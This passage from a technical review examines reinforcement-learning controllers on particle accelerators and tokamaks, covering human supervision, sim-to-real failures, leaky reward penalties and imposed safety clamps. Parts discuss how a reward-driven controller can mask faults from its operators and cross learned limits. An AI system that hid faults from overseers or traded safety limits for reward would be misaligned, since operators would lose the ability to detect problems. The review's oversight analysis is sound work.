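| Median final error | 39 micrometres | 60 micrometres |
| Average time to finish | 18 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
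| Interval between adjustments | As little as 1 second | 10 to 20 seconds |

The policies were certainly faster than the experts, but the experts finished slightly closer to the target, by about as much as the screen can resolve. Kaiser's conclusion that the policies outperformed the experts is therefore clearly true only of speed. The size of the speed advantage depends on when the job counts as done. The operators were only slightly behind after five minutes and spent much of the remaining time on fine adjustments. An earlier talk, *Learning-based Optimisation of Particle Accelerators Under Partial Observability Without Real-World Training* (Kaiser, Stein and Eichler, 2022), gave the advantage as up to four times, whereas the figures in the dissertation put it at about 16. Neither ratio deserves much weight, because the comparison involved only two people and one target.

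In later results, learned policies were also faster than people. On the CAFe II accelerator, according to Anzalone, policies corrected the beam's orbit in about a tenth of the time human experts took. *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a policy at the COSY ring in Jülich matched human operators and needed substantially less time.

An operator at DESY would have had plenty of time to approve each of the policy's moves. Each step took 10 to 20 seconds, so a 1.1-minute run contained between three and seven steps. If the operator had spent ten extra seconds on each, the run would have taken about two minutes, still far less than 18.

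It is less clear that the approval would mean much. The policy changed all five magnets at once. The operators changed one at a time, started with either the beam's position or its focus, and used only two of the three quadrupoles in their final settings. This last habit was sound, because the vertical steering magnet pushes the beam off-centre in the third quadrupole, which then deflects it further. Someone who tunes this way cannot easily tell whether a simultaneous change to five magnets is sensible.

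Operators would find it hardest to approve steps when the beam missed the screen. The policy could usually bring it back in a few steps, presumably by relying on the magnet settings, but an operator watching the screen would have no way to judge the proposed change. Pausing the run when no beam is visible, or when a proposed change is unusually large, would make better use of operators' attention than asking them to confirm every step. Approval is worth reconsidering for language-model agents, since many of their actions are slow enough for a person to read first.

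Simulation scores are a poor substitute for watching the real machine. Kaiser later ran each of the three policies on 200 targets at ARES. The policy with the lowest median error in simulation, 6 micrometres, had the highest on the accelerator, 51 micrometres, so a supervisor choosing by simulated error would have picked the worst one. It came within 40 micrometres of the target in 89% of simulated trials but only 45% of real ones. A shorter limit on the number of steps caused part of the drop, but the other two policies had the same limit and still came that close in 61% and 66% of real trials.

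### People as supervisors

These comparisons measure how well people tune a beam, not how well they notice that a policy is tuning it badly, which is what supervision requires. *Neural Networks for Modeling and Control of Particle Accelerators* (2016) gives some idea of the skill involved. It observes that people can act on only a few parameters at once, although experienced operators become quick at handling complicated behaviour on a machine they know well.

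At SLAC, a laboratory in California, operators tune an X-ray laser with 27 parameters, and the best settings shift as the equipment drifts. They can't try everything, since there are about $10^{28}$ different orders in which to adjust the parameters. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (2024) describes how operators learn on the job to recognise common problems and the known remedies. *Reversing the Lens* (2025) used about 350,000 log entries from 2009 to 2022 to study this expertise, and counted people as experts only after more than four years.

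Such records can show how skill builds up, but not how it fades when a program takes over the work, though the risk is clear. Kaiser notes that some facilities spend over 2,000 hours a year on tuning, and presents this as time to save. New operators also use those hours to learn what a healthy machine looks like. If a policy does the routine tuning, people will step in mainly when it fails, which is when the problem is hardest and they are most out of practice. Regular manual shifts would preserve some of the skill but would use up some of the time saved.

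Alarms can overwhelm a supervisor too. If the learned fault predictor at the Spallation Neutron Source advised the crew instead of aborting pulses, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce a false alarm every 17 seconds on average. The crew could not investigate them all and would soon start dismissing real alarms as well. A program that only advises can therefore leave people worse informed than an automatic stop with a well-chosen threshold would.

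Misplaced trust may be the hardest problem, because a good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. J-PARC's shift leader did this by hand when the yield dropped, and a learned controller rewarded for yield would do it without anyone noticing. Anzalone describes a simulation of the LHC feedback that controls the frequency of the beam's sideways oscillations. With one of its 16 magnets stuck at a random setting, the conventional controller failed every test, while a learned policy still succeeded in a third of them. This tolerance is useful during a run, but it means the crew can no longer infer from a beam close to its target that all the magnets work.

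### What an operator needs to see

A display for supervising a learned controller therefore has to show the controller's commands as well as the result. The commands should appear next to their limits and usual values, so that operators can see when the controller is working unusually hard to keep a reading normal. Operators also need to know whether the measurements are valid and how old the policy is. On CERN's AWAKE beamline, Anzalone reports, policies tested weeks or months after training needed more steps or failed to reach a good setting, because the machine had drifted.

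None of this explains why a policy chooses one command over another. Researchers at Jefferson Lab in Virginia and their colleagues have made part of that reasoning readable. The lab's main accelerator, CEBAF, speeds up electrons in two long rows of superconducting cavities. Operators set a gradient for each cavity, which is roughly the strength of its accelerating field. The total energy gained in one row is

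$$E=\sum_i G_i\,\ell_i$$

where $G_i$ is the gradient of cavity $i$ and $\ell_i$ is its length. The north row has 197 cavities, and together they must come within 2 million electronvolts (MeV) of a 1,050 MeV target. Many combinations will do it, but some produce a lot of heat and others often trip the machine.

Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, trained policies to reduce heat, trips or both while staying in this energy band. Alongside each policy, their program fitted an equation for the energy. It started with a library of simple mathematical terms, such as the gradients and their powers, and gave each term a weight so that the weighted sum predicted the energy. Training then adjusted the policy to earn a high reward while keeping the predicted energy inside the band. For a small test with eight cavities,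 the equation came out as

$$E = 20.08 + 0.69\,G_0 + 1.48\,G_1 + \dots + 1.29\,G_7$$

Nearly all the more complicated terms had weights close to zero, as the known physics predicts. A user can then check each remaining weight against the correct value for its cavity. The weights also reflect each cavity's permitted range, so they are not simply lengths. A large squared term or a weight with the wrong sign would be a reason not to run the policy.

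On the full north row, the team trained each type of policy eight times for each of the three objectives. The policies with a readable equation ended in the energy band in 22 of the 24 runs. A version that used a neural network to predict the energy did so in all 24, and standard RL did so in only 4. In this test, using a readable equation instead of a neural network reduced success little, if at all, and having a separate model of the energy helped a great deal.

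The equation describes the constraint, but a neural network that nobody can read still picks the gradients, and in two runs it missed the band. Colen and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what the equation can do when they say an operator can use it to verify that the agent bases its decisions on correct physics. It would be more reliable to calculate the energy from the equation before each command goes out and block any command that would take the energy outside the band.

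An operator can't judge from a correct equation whether the goal was wise. When the reward was based only on heat, the readable version settled at 2,429 watts and about nine trips an hour. When it was based only on trips, the heat rose to 2,736 watts and the trips fell to about one every two hours. An operator who asked only for low heat would have had 11% less heat than one who asked only for few trips, but about 17 times as many beam interruptions. In another test, the team let the user set the balance between heat and trips after training, so that a crew could correct such a choice without training a new policy.

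All of these tests ran on computer models of CEBAF. The researchers had programmed the correct energy equation into the models, so they could confirm that the method had recovered it. On the real machine, drifting calibrations and noisy measurements would distort the fitted weights, and an operator would have to decide whether an odd-looking term came from a flaw in the equation or a fault in a cavity.

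## Controllers trained in simulation and run on a tokamak

A tokamak is even less suited than an accelerator to learning by trial and error, because shots are scarcer than beam time and a bad command can end in a disruption. Researchers therefore train the policy in simulation and freeze it before connecting it to the real coils. The transfer works if the policy can cope with the simulator's errors. Several teams have tried this with different kinds of simulator and different policy inputs, and those choices affect how much people can check before a shot.

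### The first transfer, on TCV

In 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the Lausanne technical university EPFL were the first to control a tokamak's coils with a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Degrave and colleagues began with a physics simulator. Given the coil voltages, it calculates how the currents change in the coils, the metal vessel and the plasma, and what shape the plasma takes when the magnetic force balances its pressure. It doesn't calculate how heat and current spread inside the plasma, and instead uses two adjustable numbers, one for the pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates at the centre.

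The designers then wrote a reward for each experiment. Every objective, such as the plasma current or the position of the boundary, earned a score between 0 and 1, and a formula combined the scores. In a follow-up by the same two institutions, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, write one such formula as

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

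where $x_i$ is the score for objective $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\alpha$ is zero or negative. With equal weights and $\alpha=-5$, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.33, far below their average of 0.6. The policy therefore can't make up for a badly placed boundary by holding the current very accurately.

Training used two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which turns 92 magnetic and current measurements, together with the targets, into coil voltages. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the training algorithm adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. The actor has to be small, at about 266,000 adjustable numbers, because it must calculate each command within 50 microseconds on the tokamak. The critic is used only in training, so it could be larger, at about 718,000, and keep a memory of earlier measurements,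 which helps it infer what the sensors don't measure directly. A critic without this memory did worse, even when the team enlarged it to 3.4 million adjustable numbers.

Training in simulation takes a lot of computing. Tracey and colleagues report that one simulator step takes about two seconds on a single processor core, so simulating one second of plasma, or 10,000 steps, takes more than five hours. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 simulators at once and still needed one to three days to train most policies. The follow-up cut training time for one task from about 40 hours to 10 by starting some simulations partway through the shot.

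The simulator could not match the next real plasma exactly, because nobody knows that plasma's resistivity or internal profile in advance. At the start of each simulated shot, the team therefore drew new values for the resistivity, the pressure and the concentration of the current from ranges based on past experiments. The policy did not receive these values. Training of this kind looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

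$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\xi$ stands for the hidden plasma properties, $p$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ for the discount on later rewards. A policy that does well across the whole range should also do well on the real plasma, provided that the real plasma falls within it. Nothing in the formula covers a plasma that falls outside.

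The team also simulated noise and delays in the sensor signals, and gave the simulated power supplies a delay and a voltage offset that varied from one shot to the next. A simulated shot ended early, with a large penalty, if it crossed an operating limit.

On TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the frozen policy at a preset time. The policy then set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. In the main test it raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and brought it back. Over the full window, from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.62 kiloamperes (kA) in plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, well within the targets of 5 kA and 2 centimetres. The shape figure is less precise than it looks, because the team calculated the boundary after the shot from magnetic measurements,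 using a method that typically agrees with camera images to about a centimetre.

The most unusual result was a pair of "droplets", two separate plasmas in one vessel, which the policy held for the whole 200-millisecond test. The team changed little more than the simulated starting state and the reward to produce them. Degrave and colleagues thought that existing methods could probably stabilise droplets too, after extensive design work. The result is therefore stronger evidence that RL saves effort than that it can do things conventional control can't.

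The same flexibility means that training determines whatever the designer leaves unspecified. For example, when the reward covered only position and current, the trained policy made the plasma rounder, which removes the vertical instability.

### When a better simulation score doesn't help

To improve accuracy, Tracey and colleagues tried a stricter reward that kept rising as the error shrank, even when the error was already small. They tested it on a simple task, holding the plasma in one shape for a second.

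| Policy | Boundary error in simulation | Boundary error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training with stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The updated training reduced the error both in simulation and on the tokamak. The stricter reward then halved the error in simulation but increased it by about a quarter on the tokamak. Each policy was tested in one shot, so the difference between the last two on the tokamak could be chance, but the stricter reward clearly did not bring the improvement seen in simulation. The team suspected that the plasma's resistivity was close to the edge of the range used in training, and that the policy trained with the stricter reward performed less well under those conditions. That policy's error was small at first and grew during the shot.

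The team also tried a "snowflake", a shape with two X-points close together. An X-point is where the magnetic surface that bounds the plasma crosses itself, and the plasma's exhaust leaves from there. In simulation, the error in the X-points' positions fell from 3.46 to 0.27 centimetres. On TCV, it fell only from 3.66 to 1.74. Vertical oscillations then grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. As with the beam-tuning policies at DESY, a difference of a few millimetres in simulation is no reason to choose one policy over another.

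### Shot 201382 on DIII-D

DIII-D normally controls the plasma's shape in two stages. A program reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements, and PID controllers then correct errors in its shape. Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, replaced both stages with one small neural network. The network took raw signals from magnetic sensors and coils and issued commands for 18 shaping coils every 250 microseconds (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025). The team trained four controllers, each in less than a day, and could run them at the end of other experimenters' shots. Each controller worked only with a particular wiring between coils and power supplies, which the crew can change from shot to shot.

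The first test, shot 201381, lasted half a second. A separate conventional loop, running 20,000 times a second, helped hold the plasma's vertical position. In the next test, shot 201382, the policy was in control for three seconds, three times as long as any simulated shot in its training. According to a shorter account by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, the conventional loop was switched off one second after the handoff, so the policy held the plasma alone for the last two seconds, and control got no worse.

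The heating was stronger than in the shot on which the team had based the training. The policy kept the centre of the plasma at its target, so an operator watching only the centre would have thought the shot successful, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. The plasma grew because its pressure was higher and because the policy produced 15% less total current in the shaping coils.

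The cause was that the simulated plasmas received no outside heating. Each started at a random temperature and cooled during the simulated shot, so the policy was trained extensively on falling pressure but very little on pressure that stayed high. On the tokamak, controllers trained this way kept shape errors below 2 centimetres at low pressure, but the errors grew as the pressure rose.

For the next two controllers, the team took temperature and density profiles measured on DIII-D, multiplied them by a random factor of up to four, and held them constant through each simulated shot. These controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre. The centre no longer moved visibly when the heating changed or when frozen fuel pellets entered the plasma. Across 11 shots with the same target, one of the two controllers usually kept the average distance between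 the boundary and its target under 1.2 centimetres.

These statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, because the team wanted to exclude transients, which are where a controller is most likely to perform poorly. Averaging around the boundary also obscures local errors, such as those in the height of the X-point, which reached 4 centimetres. The new treatment of pressure may not explain all of the improvement, because the later controllers also trained from more data. They had 2,230 plasma states from 14 discharges, while the controller in shot 201382 had 119 from five.

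Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power plant could treat any condition outside the randomised range as a failure and trigger machine protection. One advantage is that an engineer could compare the planned shot with a list of ranges beforehand. However, this check would probably have passed shot 201382, because the starting temperatures in the first training method already spanned more than DIII-D's usual range. Training didn't include a plasma that stayed hot, and a list of starting values doesn't show this.

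### The 2026 follow-up

The first DIII-D controllers each held a fixed shape. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a single policy on 120 shapes from past shots and switched the target at random every quarter of a second. At the start of every simulated shot, they also blanked out each of the 114 magnetic sensors with a probability of 30%, which was realistic because 33 of them were out of use on the machine.

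In two shots on DIII-D, the policy moved the X-point inwards by 5 centimetres and held the plasma's centre at two positions 2.5 centimetres apart. But in one of them, shot 205576, the X-point was on average 6.9 centimetres from its target. The policy had missed by 1.0 centimetre in the simulator used for training and by 2.8 centimetres in a second, independent simulator. Testing on another simulator is a sensible precaution, but in this case it did little to reveal how large the error would be on the tokamak.

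One possible explanation, according to Sorokin and colleagues, is that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a constant offset, which the conventional reconstruction program has been calibrated to correct for. A policy that works from raw signals saves the time reconstruction takes but loses years of accumulated corrections. The conventional controller was also more accurate in the second simulator, with shape errors of 1.9 to 2.7 centimetres, compared with 3.4 to 4.5 for the policy. The conventional controller had been tuned for that operating point, and it needs sensors that the policy can do without.

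To make the network easier to examine, the team attached a simple linear readout to its last hidden layer and trained the readout to estimate how far the boundary was from the target. On recorded DIII-D shots, the readout agreed with the usual offline reconstruction to between 1.2 and 1.4 centimetres. Before loading a new policy, engineers could run old recordings through it and look for shapes or sensor failures that make the estimate inaccurate. An inaccurate estimate would be a clear reason to hold the policy back, although a policy with accurate estimates could still give bad commands.

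### A simple simulator on EAST

EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, China, has superconducting coils that sit far from the plasma and respond slowly. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, Wang and Wang kept the conventional reconstruction and replaced only the PID stage with a learned policy. They trained it on a very simple simulator, a linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid object. The policy received 11 errors, covering the plasma current, eight points on the boundary and the magnetic field at the X-point. It also received these errors from the previous 20 steps, because the vessel delays the coils' effect by more than 20 milliseconds.

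In shot 152246, a conventional controller held the plasma for three seconds and the policy then took over. The errors fell quickly, but after 2.06 seconds the current in one coil passed its limit of 12.5 kA and the protection system ended the shot. Wang and Wang attribute this to conditions that training had not covered. Their description of the policy suggests a more specific reason, which is that neither the 11 errors nor the reward included coil currents, so the policy could not detect the approaching limit and had not been trained to avoid it. The simulated shots also lasted only two seconds, which may have been too short for a slow rise in current to matter.

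The team then scaled down the X-point signal and filtered out its slowly varying part before it reached the policy. Presumably this stopped the policy from steadily increasing its response to an error it could not remove. The next reported shot, 152727, lasted until the plasma current had fallen to about 75 kA, when another coil overloaded. Shot 152845 ran to its planned end. In these two shots, the error in the X-point field was 3.5 to 6.5 times as large as in the first shot, but the shape error was similar or smaller, at 1.0 and 2.2 centimetres compared with 2.1.

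Wang and Wang also ran the policy at 350 kA after training it at 250 kA. It kept the plasma stable, but the shape error rose to 5.2 centimetres. This robustness is useful for avoiding loss of the plasma, but the control is poor for studying a particular shape. They report better tracking than PID control, but their table of experimental errors covers only shots under the policy.

An advantage of this approach is that an engineer can read the model and know what each input means. Here, a quick look at the list of inputs would have been enough for an engineer to ask what would happen if a coil reached its limit.

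### A simulator learned from old shots on HL-3

The team at HL-3, a tokamak at the Southwestern Institute of Physics in China, built its simulator from a neural network instead of physics equations. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they fitted the network to 832 past discharges. This surrogate model predicts the plasma current, shape and coil currents one millisecond ahead, using data from the previous 30 milliseconds. To simulate a whole discharge, it has to work from its own predictions, so small errors build up. The team countered this by gradually replacing the recorded data with the model's own output during training.

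Once the surrogate was finished, training a policy on it took 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card. In shot 12781, the policy sent commands to 17 coils 1,000 times a second for 400 milliseconds. In shot 6698, the team asked for a triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma is, that was 0.2 lower than in training. Within 90 milliseconds, the upper and lower values reached 0.131 and 0.423, close to the targets of 0.128 and 0.396. Both tests were too short to reveal a slow rise in coil current like the one on EAST.

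A surrogate fitted to old shots is least reliable under conditions operators have not yet run. One surrogate trained on discharges of 300 to 600 kA was wrong by 153 kA on a 700 kA discharge. Adding two to four shots at 700 kA to the training data reduced the average error by about 90%, but operators have to run those shots with another controller first.

Wu and colleagues kept the policy's inputs readable. A second network converts the magnetic signals into the plasma current and six measures of position and shape, so an engineer can vary one of these values and see how the policy's commands change. The simulator can't be inspected this way, so people can judge it only by comparing its predictions with real discharges left out of the training data.

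### Planning the ramp-down in advance

In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used RL to plan the ramp-down but kept it out of the real-time loop. Physics simulators handle this phase badly because so much changes at once. The team combined simple equations for energy and particles with small neural networks and fitted the model to 311 past pulses, only five of which were in the high-performance regime they cared about.

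This policy took only time as input, $a=\pi(t)$, rather than observations, $a=\pi(o)$, so training produced a fixed schedule for the plasma current, shape and heating. People programmed the schedule into TCV's control system and conventional controllers followed it, so the policy's role was only advisory.

The original ramp-down had disrupted with about 80 kA of current and 4 kJ of energy left in the plasma. The goal was to reach 40 kA and 0.5 kJ before any disruption. An early attempt, shot 81751, disrupted when the plasma lost vertical stability. The planned shape was stable enough, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the instability grow about ten times faster. The team added random gap errors to the training and produced a new schedule. A later shot had similar errors without the same loss of stability.

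The last five shots all ended at low current and energy. Two of them started from 170 kA instead of 140 kA, and the training set had no ramp-down data from such plasmas. Wang and colleagues urge caution about the statistics because the experiment had only nine shots, two of which were used to fix a software fault. The improvement in energy was statistically significant with or without the two software-fault shots, but the improvement in current was significant only without them.

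This arrangement gives people the most to inspect. They can plot the whole schedule, compare it with the machine's limits, and change or reject it. They can also record the model's predictions and check them afterwards. But inspecting the planned values would not have revealed the problem in shot 81751, which came from how the plasma responded to small departures from the plan. A fixed schedule also can't adjust when something fails during a shot. In shot 82877 a heating beam failed, and the plasma happened to survive.

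Wang and colleagues observe that the schedules were fairly simple, and that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. If so, operators could get much of the benefit without RL.

### What people can check before a shot

The five approaches differ in what they leave open to inspection:

| Trial | Model used for training | What the policy turns into what | Most useful check beforehand |
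|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022 | Physics simulator | Raw signals into 19 coil voltages | Simulate the planned shot |
| DIII-D | Physics simulator that includes heat | Raw signals into 18 coil commands | Simulate the shot; test the 2026 shape readout on old recordings |
| EAST | Linear physics model | 11 errors, with their history, into coil voltages | Read the model and look for missing inputs |
| HL-3 | Network fitted to 832 discharges | Seven plasma quantities and their targets into 17 coil voltages | Compare the model with discharges it was not fitted to |
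| TCV ramp-down | Equations and networks fitted to 311 pulses | Time into a schedule of targets | Read and edit the schedule; simulate likely errors |

A simulation of one planned shot is little guide to nearby ones, which matters if an experimenter changes the target at the last minute. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to start up plasmas in a simulation of EAST, then tested it on 1,024 combinations of target current, density and shape to see which it could handle. The policy was supposed to move the plasma off the wall, form two X-points and hold that shape until the end. It formed the shape in 86% of cases and held it to the end in 58%. At currents up to 300 kA it held the shape in nearly three quarters of cases, but above that in only 28%.

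Two targets explained most of the failures to form the shape. Success was likely if

$$a > 0.204\,I_p - 37.8$$

where $a$ is the plasma's minor radius, half its width, in centimetres and $I_p$ is its current in kA. At 350 kA, for example, the plasma needs a minor radius of about 34 centimetres. An operator can apply a rule like this in seconds, without understanding the network. It describes the simulated machine, though, and the misplaced X-point on DIII-D is a reason to confirm such a boundary with a few cautious shots. Adishchev and colleagues intend this policy for designing shots offline, and list EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak, as a fifth machine on which researchers have demonstrated magnetic control by RL. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) deals with one part of that job.

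Other recent work gives neural networks a narrower task or trains them differently. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experiment on MAST Upgrade in England in which networks help calculate the combinations of coil currents that engineers usually work out in advance. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* presents an alternative to deep RL that shaped the plasma precisely on TCV, and identifies routine operation as future work. The HL-3 policy in *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles many shapes without retraining, but has so far done so only in simulation.

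### Proposals for SPARC and ITER

A bad shot can do more damage at the next large tokamaks. SPARC, which the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, and ITER will both start with modest plasmas and raise performance in steps. Each step needs care because it can make disruptions more common. When operators at JET, a large tokamak in England, raised the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes, the share of pulses that disrupted rose from about 20% to about 50%.

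Wang and colleagues, whose work Commonwealth Fusion Systems partly funded, argue that planning schedules offline suits such machines better than real-time RL. After each step, the team would retrain the model on the new shots and plan the next ramp-down, which took under ten hours on TCV. The model would first need to include effects that caused many disruptions at JET, such as impurities building up in the plasma. Operators might also prepare a library of schedules and choose among them during a shot, which would be less rigid than following a single plan.

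Wu and colleagues have real-time control in mind, and note that ITER should be able to fire its next pulse after as little as 30 minutes. Their 22 minutes of training would fit into that gap. That would leave eight minutes for people to test the new policy and decide whether to use it, and no time to update the simulator with data from the last pulse. An overnight cycle like TCV's is slower, but it gives physicists a morning to review the plan.

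## Limits a controller learns and limits imposed on it

People can test a policy before a shot only in the states they think of. In other states, its behaviour depends on the limits that apply to it. A learned limit is a preference the policy acquired in training because the designers took away reward or ended the run whenever the simulated machine crossed a boundary. An imposed limit is a rule that code or hardware enforces regardless of what the policy outputs. On EAST, nothing in training discouraged large coil currents, so only an imposed limit, the protection system's 12.5 kA threshold, stopped the current from rising further.

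On TCV, Degrave and colleagues made wide use of learned limits, which they called "learned-region avoidance". They steered training away from conditions that the simulator represented poorly, and from operating limits such as the maximum coil current. They also used the method to handle a fault in TCV's power supplies, which can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. The team gave currents near zero a poor score, and the trained policy learned to raise the voltage whenever it reversed a current, without anyone writing a rule for it. But the team did not treat such preferences as protection, and warned that their policies might still cause disruptions. They advised adding an interlock or a simpler fallback controller on any tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions.

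An engineer can read an imposed limit as a number and test whether the code enforces it, but can check a learned limit only by trying the policy in many situations and seeing whether it stays within the limit.

### Why penalties leak

A reward used on DIII-D shows how a policy can cross a limit even when training has worked as intended. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, wanted high plasma pressure without tearing modes, which break up the plasma's magnetic surfaces. Their reward was

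$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is a normalised measure of the pressure, $T$ is the predicted likelihood of tearing, from 0 to 1, and $k$ is the limit that the designers chose.

Suppose that $k$ is 0.5 and that a cautious beam power reliably gives a pressure of 2.0, which scores 2.0. A higher power gives 2.4 nine times out of ten, but the tenth time $T$ comes out at 0.7 and the score is −0.2. (These pressures and odds are invented.) The higher power averages

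$$0.9\times 2.4+0.1\times(-0.2)=2.14$$

so training favours it, although it crosses the limit one time in ten. The penalty would have to exceed 1.6 before caution paid better, and the formula never takes away more than 0.5. A penalty of 100 would make the policy far more careful, but it would still choose the higher power if the chance of crossing were below about 0.4%. A larger penalty makes crossings rarer without ruling them out, and it can also make a policy too timid to be useful.

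The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. At PSI, Haj Tahar and colleagues scored beam loss with the term

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta I_{\text{loss}}}{30}\right)$$

where $\Delta I_{\text{loss}}$ is the rise in the loss signal above its lowest reference value. The curve flattens as the loss grows. A rise of 60 costs 0.482 and a rise of 120 costs 0.500, so this term hardly distinguishes a bad loss from one twice as large. The team added a separate, strong penalty for losses that would trip an interlock.

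Policies also tend to settle at a limit, because the best score is often there. In the eight-cavity CEBAF simulation, Colen and colleagues found that a policy trained with an energy penalty soon settled at the bottom of the permitted energy band. Going 0.01 MeV below the band would have reduced the reward by only 0.05. On a real accelerator, a small calibration error could put the energy outside the band even if the policy's behaviour did not change.

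### Avoiding tearing modes, 2024

Seo and colleagues trained their policy on a surrogate model that predicted the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The policy received five profiles, including temperature, density and rotation, each measured at 33 points from the plasma's centre to its edge. It chose the total power of the neutral beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. DIII-D's conventional controllers then calculated the commands for individual beams and coils.

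To test the learned limit, the team used the surrogate to predict what the policy's commands would do in 1,000 plasma states from past experiments. When the likelihood of tearing was above 0.5, the commands reduced it in 98.6% of cases. They failed to reduce it in the rest, even though the policy had been trained on the same surrogate.

On the tokamak, a tearing mode developed at 2.6 seconds while a conventional controller was holding the pressure at 2.3, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. The team then tried policies trained with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on the estimated likelihood of tearing. With limits of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted to the planned end of the experiment's main phase. With the limit of 0.7, the estimated likelihood climbed to about 0.7 and stayed there.

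The most cautious policy kept the estimated likelihood of an instability below 0.2 until 5 seconds into the shot, but failed when a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The prediction model could detect it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy requested less beam power. However, the power was already at the minimum the physicists had imposed to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. Training had not included this minimum, so the policy had learned to rely on power cuts that were no longer available.

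Seo and colleagues conclude that the limit needs a moderate value. That may be right, but they tested each value in only one shot, and the minimum power contributed as much to the failure as the value of 0.2 did. A more practical lesson is that designers should include every imposed limit in the training simulator and still enforce it on the machine.

### PACMAN: limits around any model

Several of the same researchers later built PACMAN, DIII-D's framework for learned controllers. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes its four blocks, through which data passes in one direction:

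1. The input block collects measurements and checks them. It looks, for example, at whether the calculation of the plasma's shape converged, whether a temperature is above zero and whether the latest reading is too old.
2. The model block runs the learned models. A model normally does not run if an essential input has failed its check.
3. The controller block turns the models' outputs into requests for heating, gas or other actuators. If an input or model it needs has reported an error, the controller issues no command.
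4. The output block withholds conflicting commands, then clamps the others, meaning that it replaces any value above a set maximum or below a set minimum with that maximum or minimum. The clamps cover gas valves, beam and microwave power, mirror angles and the currents in some coils.

PACMAN belongs to the highest of three levels of control software. It requests a total beam power, for instance, and a middle-level program decides whether to accept the request and which beams to switch. Programs at the lowest level calculate the commands for the hardware. The designers compare the three levels to the experimenters, physics operators and engineers in a control room. The division is a convention that the control system doesn't enforce, and some programs on DIII-D span two levels.

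The clamps do not depend on how a model works or how well its designers trained it. This is useful because users can change the models, and can even load new weights into one of the controllers during an experimental session. The clamps guarantee only that each command is within its range, so the paper's claim that they guarantee no bad command will be executed goes too far. In the 2024 experiment, even the minimum permitted beam power was too high for the plasma. A permitted microwave power can also be harmful if the mirrors aim the microwaves at the wrong place.

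The input checks have a similar weakness. They can catch missing, old or impossible readings, but not plausible readings that are wrong, such as those with the constant offset suspected in DIII-D's magnetic signals. Some inputs come from a neural network that reconstructs the plasma's profiles, and a temperature from that network may be positive but inaccurate.

The paper acknowledges that withholding a command after a failed check can sometimes be more dangerous than sending a bad one. If a program that occasionally adjusts an accelerator's magnets stops sending commands, the magnets keep their last settings and the beam usually remains usable for a while. In a fusion experiment, however, the plasma can be heading towards an instability when a missing measurement blocks the command that might have prevented it. The designers suggest that future versions could respond to a failed check by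 starting a planned ramp-down.

*AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) describes another response to failed equipment. DIII-D heats the plasma partly with gyrotrons, powerful microwave sources. If one fails during a shot, a controller called ECHO changes the power and aim of the others to keep the heating close to its target. This approach avoids the dangers of doing nothing, but needs limits that still make sense when fewer gyrotrons are working.

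### Five experiments

The designers report five experiments in detail and mention four others. The times below are for running the model once, not for a complete cycle of measurement and control.

| Learned component | Purpose | Actuators | Model's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy | Hold a target pressure and create regions that insulate the plasma's core | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
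| Tearing-mode predictor | Avoid tearing modes | Angle of the microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
| Edge-burst predictor | Predict sudden bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | None; another controller uses the prediction | 0.2 ms |
| Wave detector | Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
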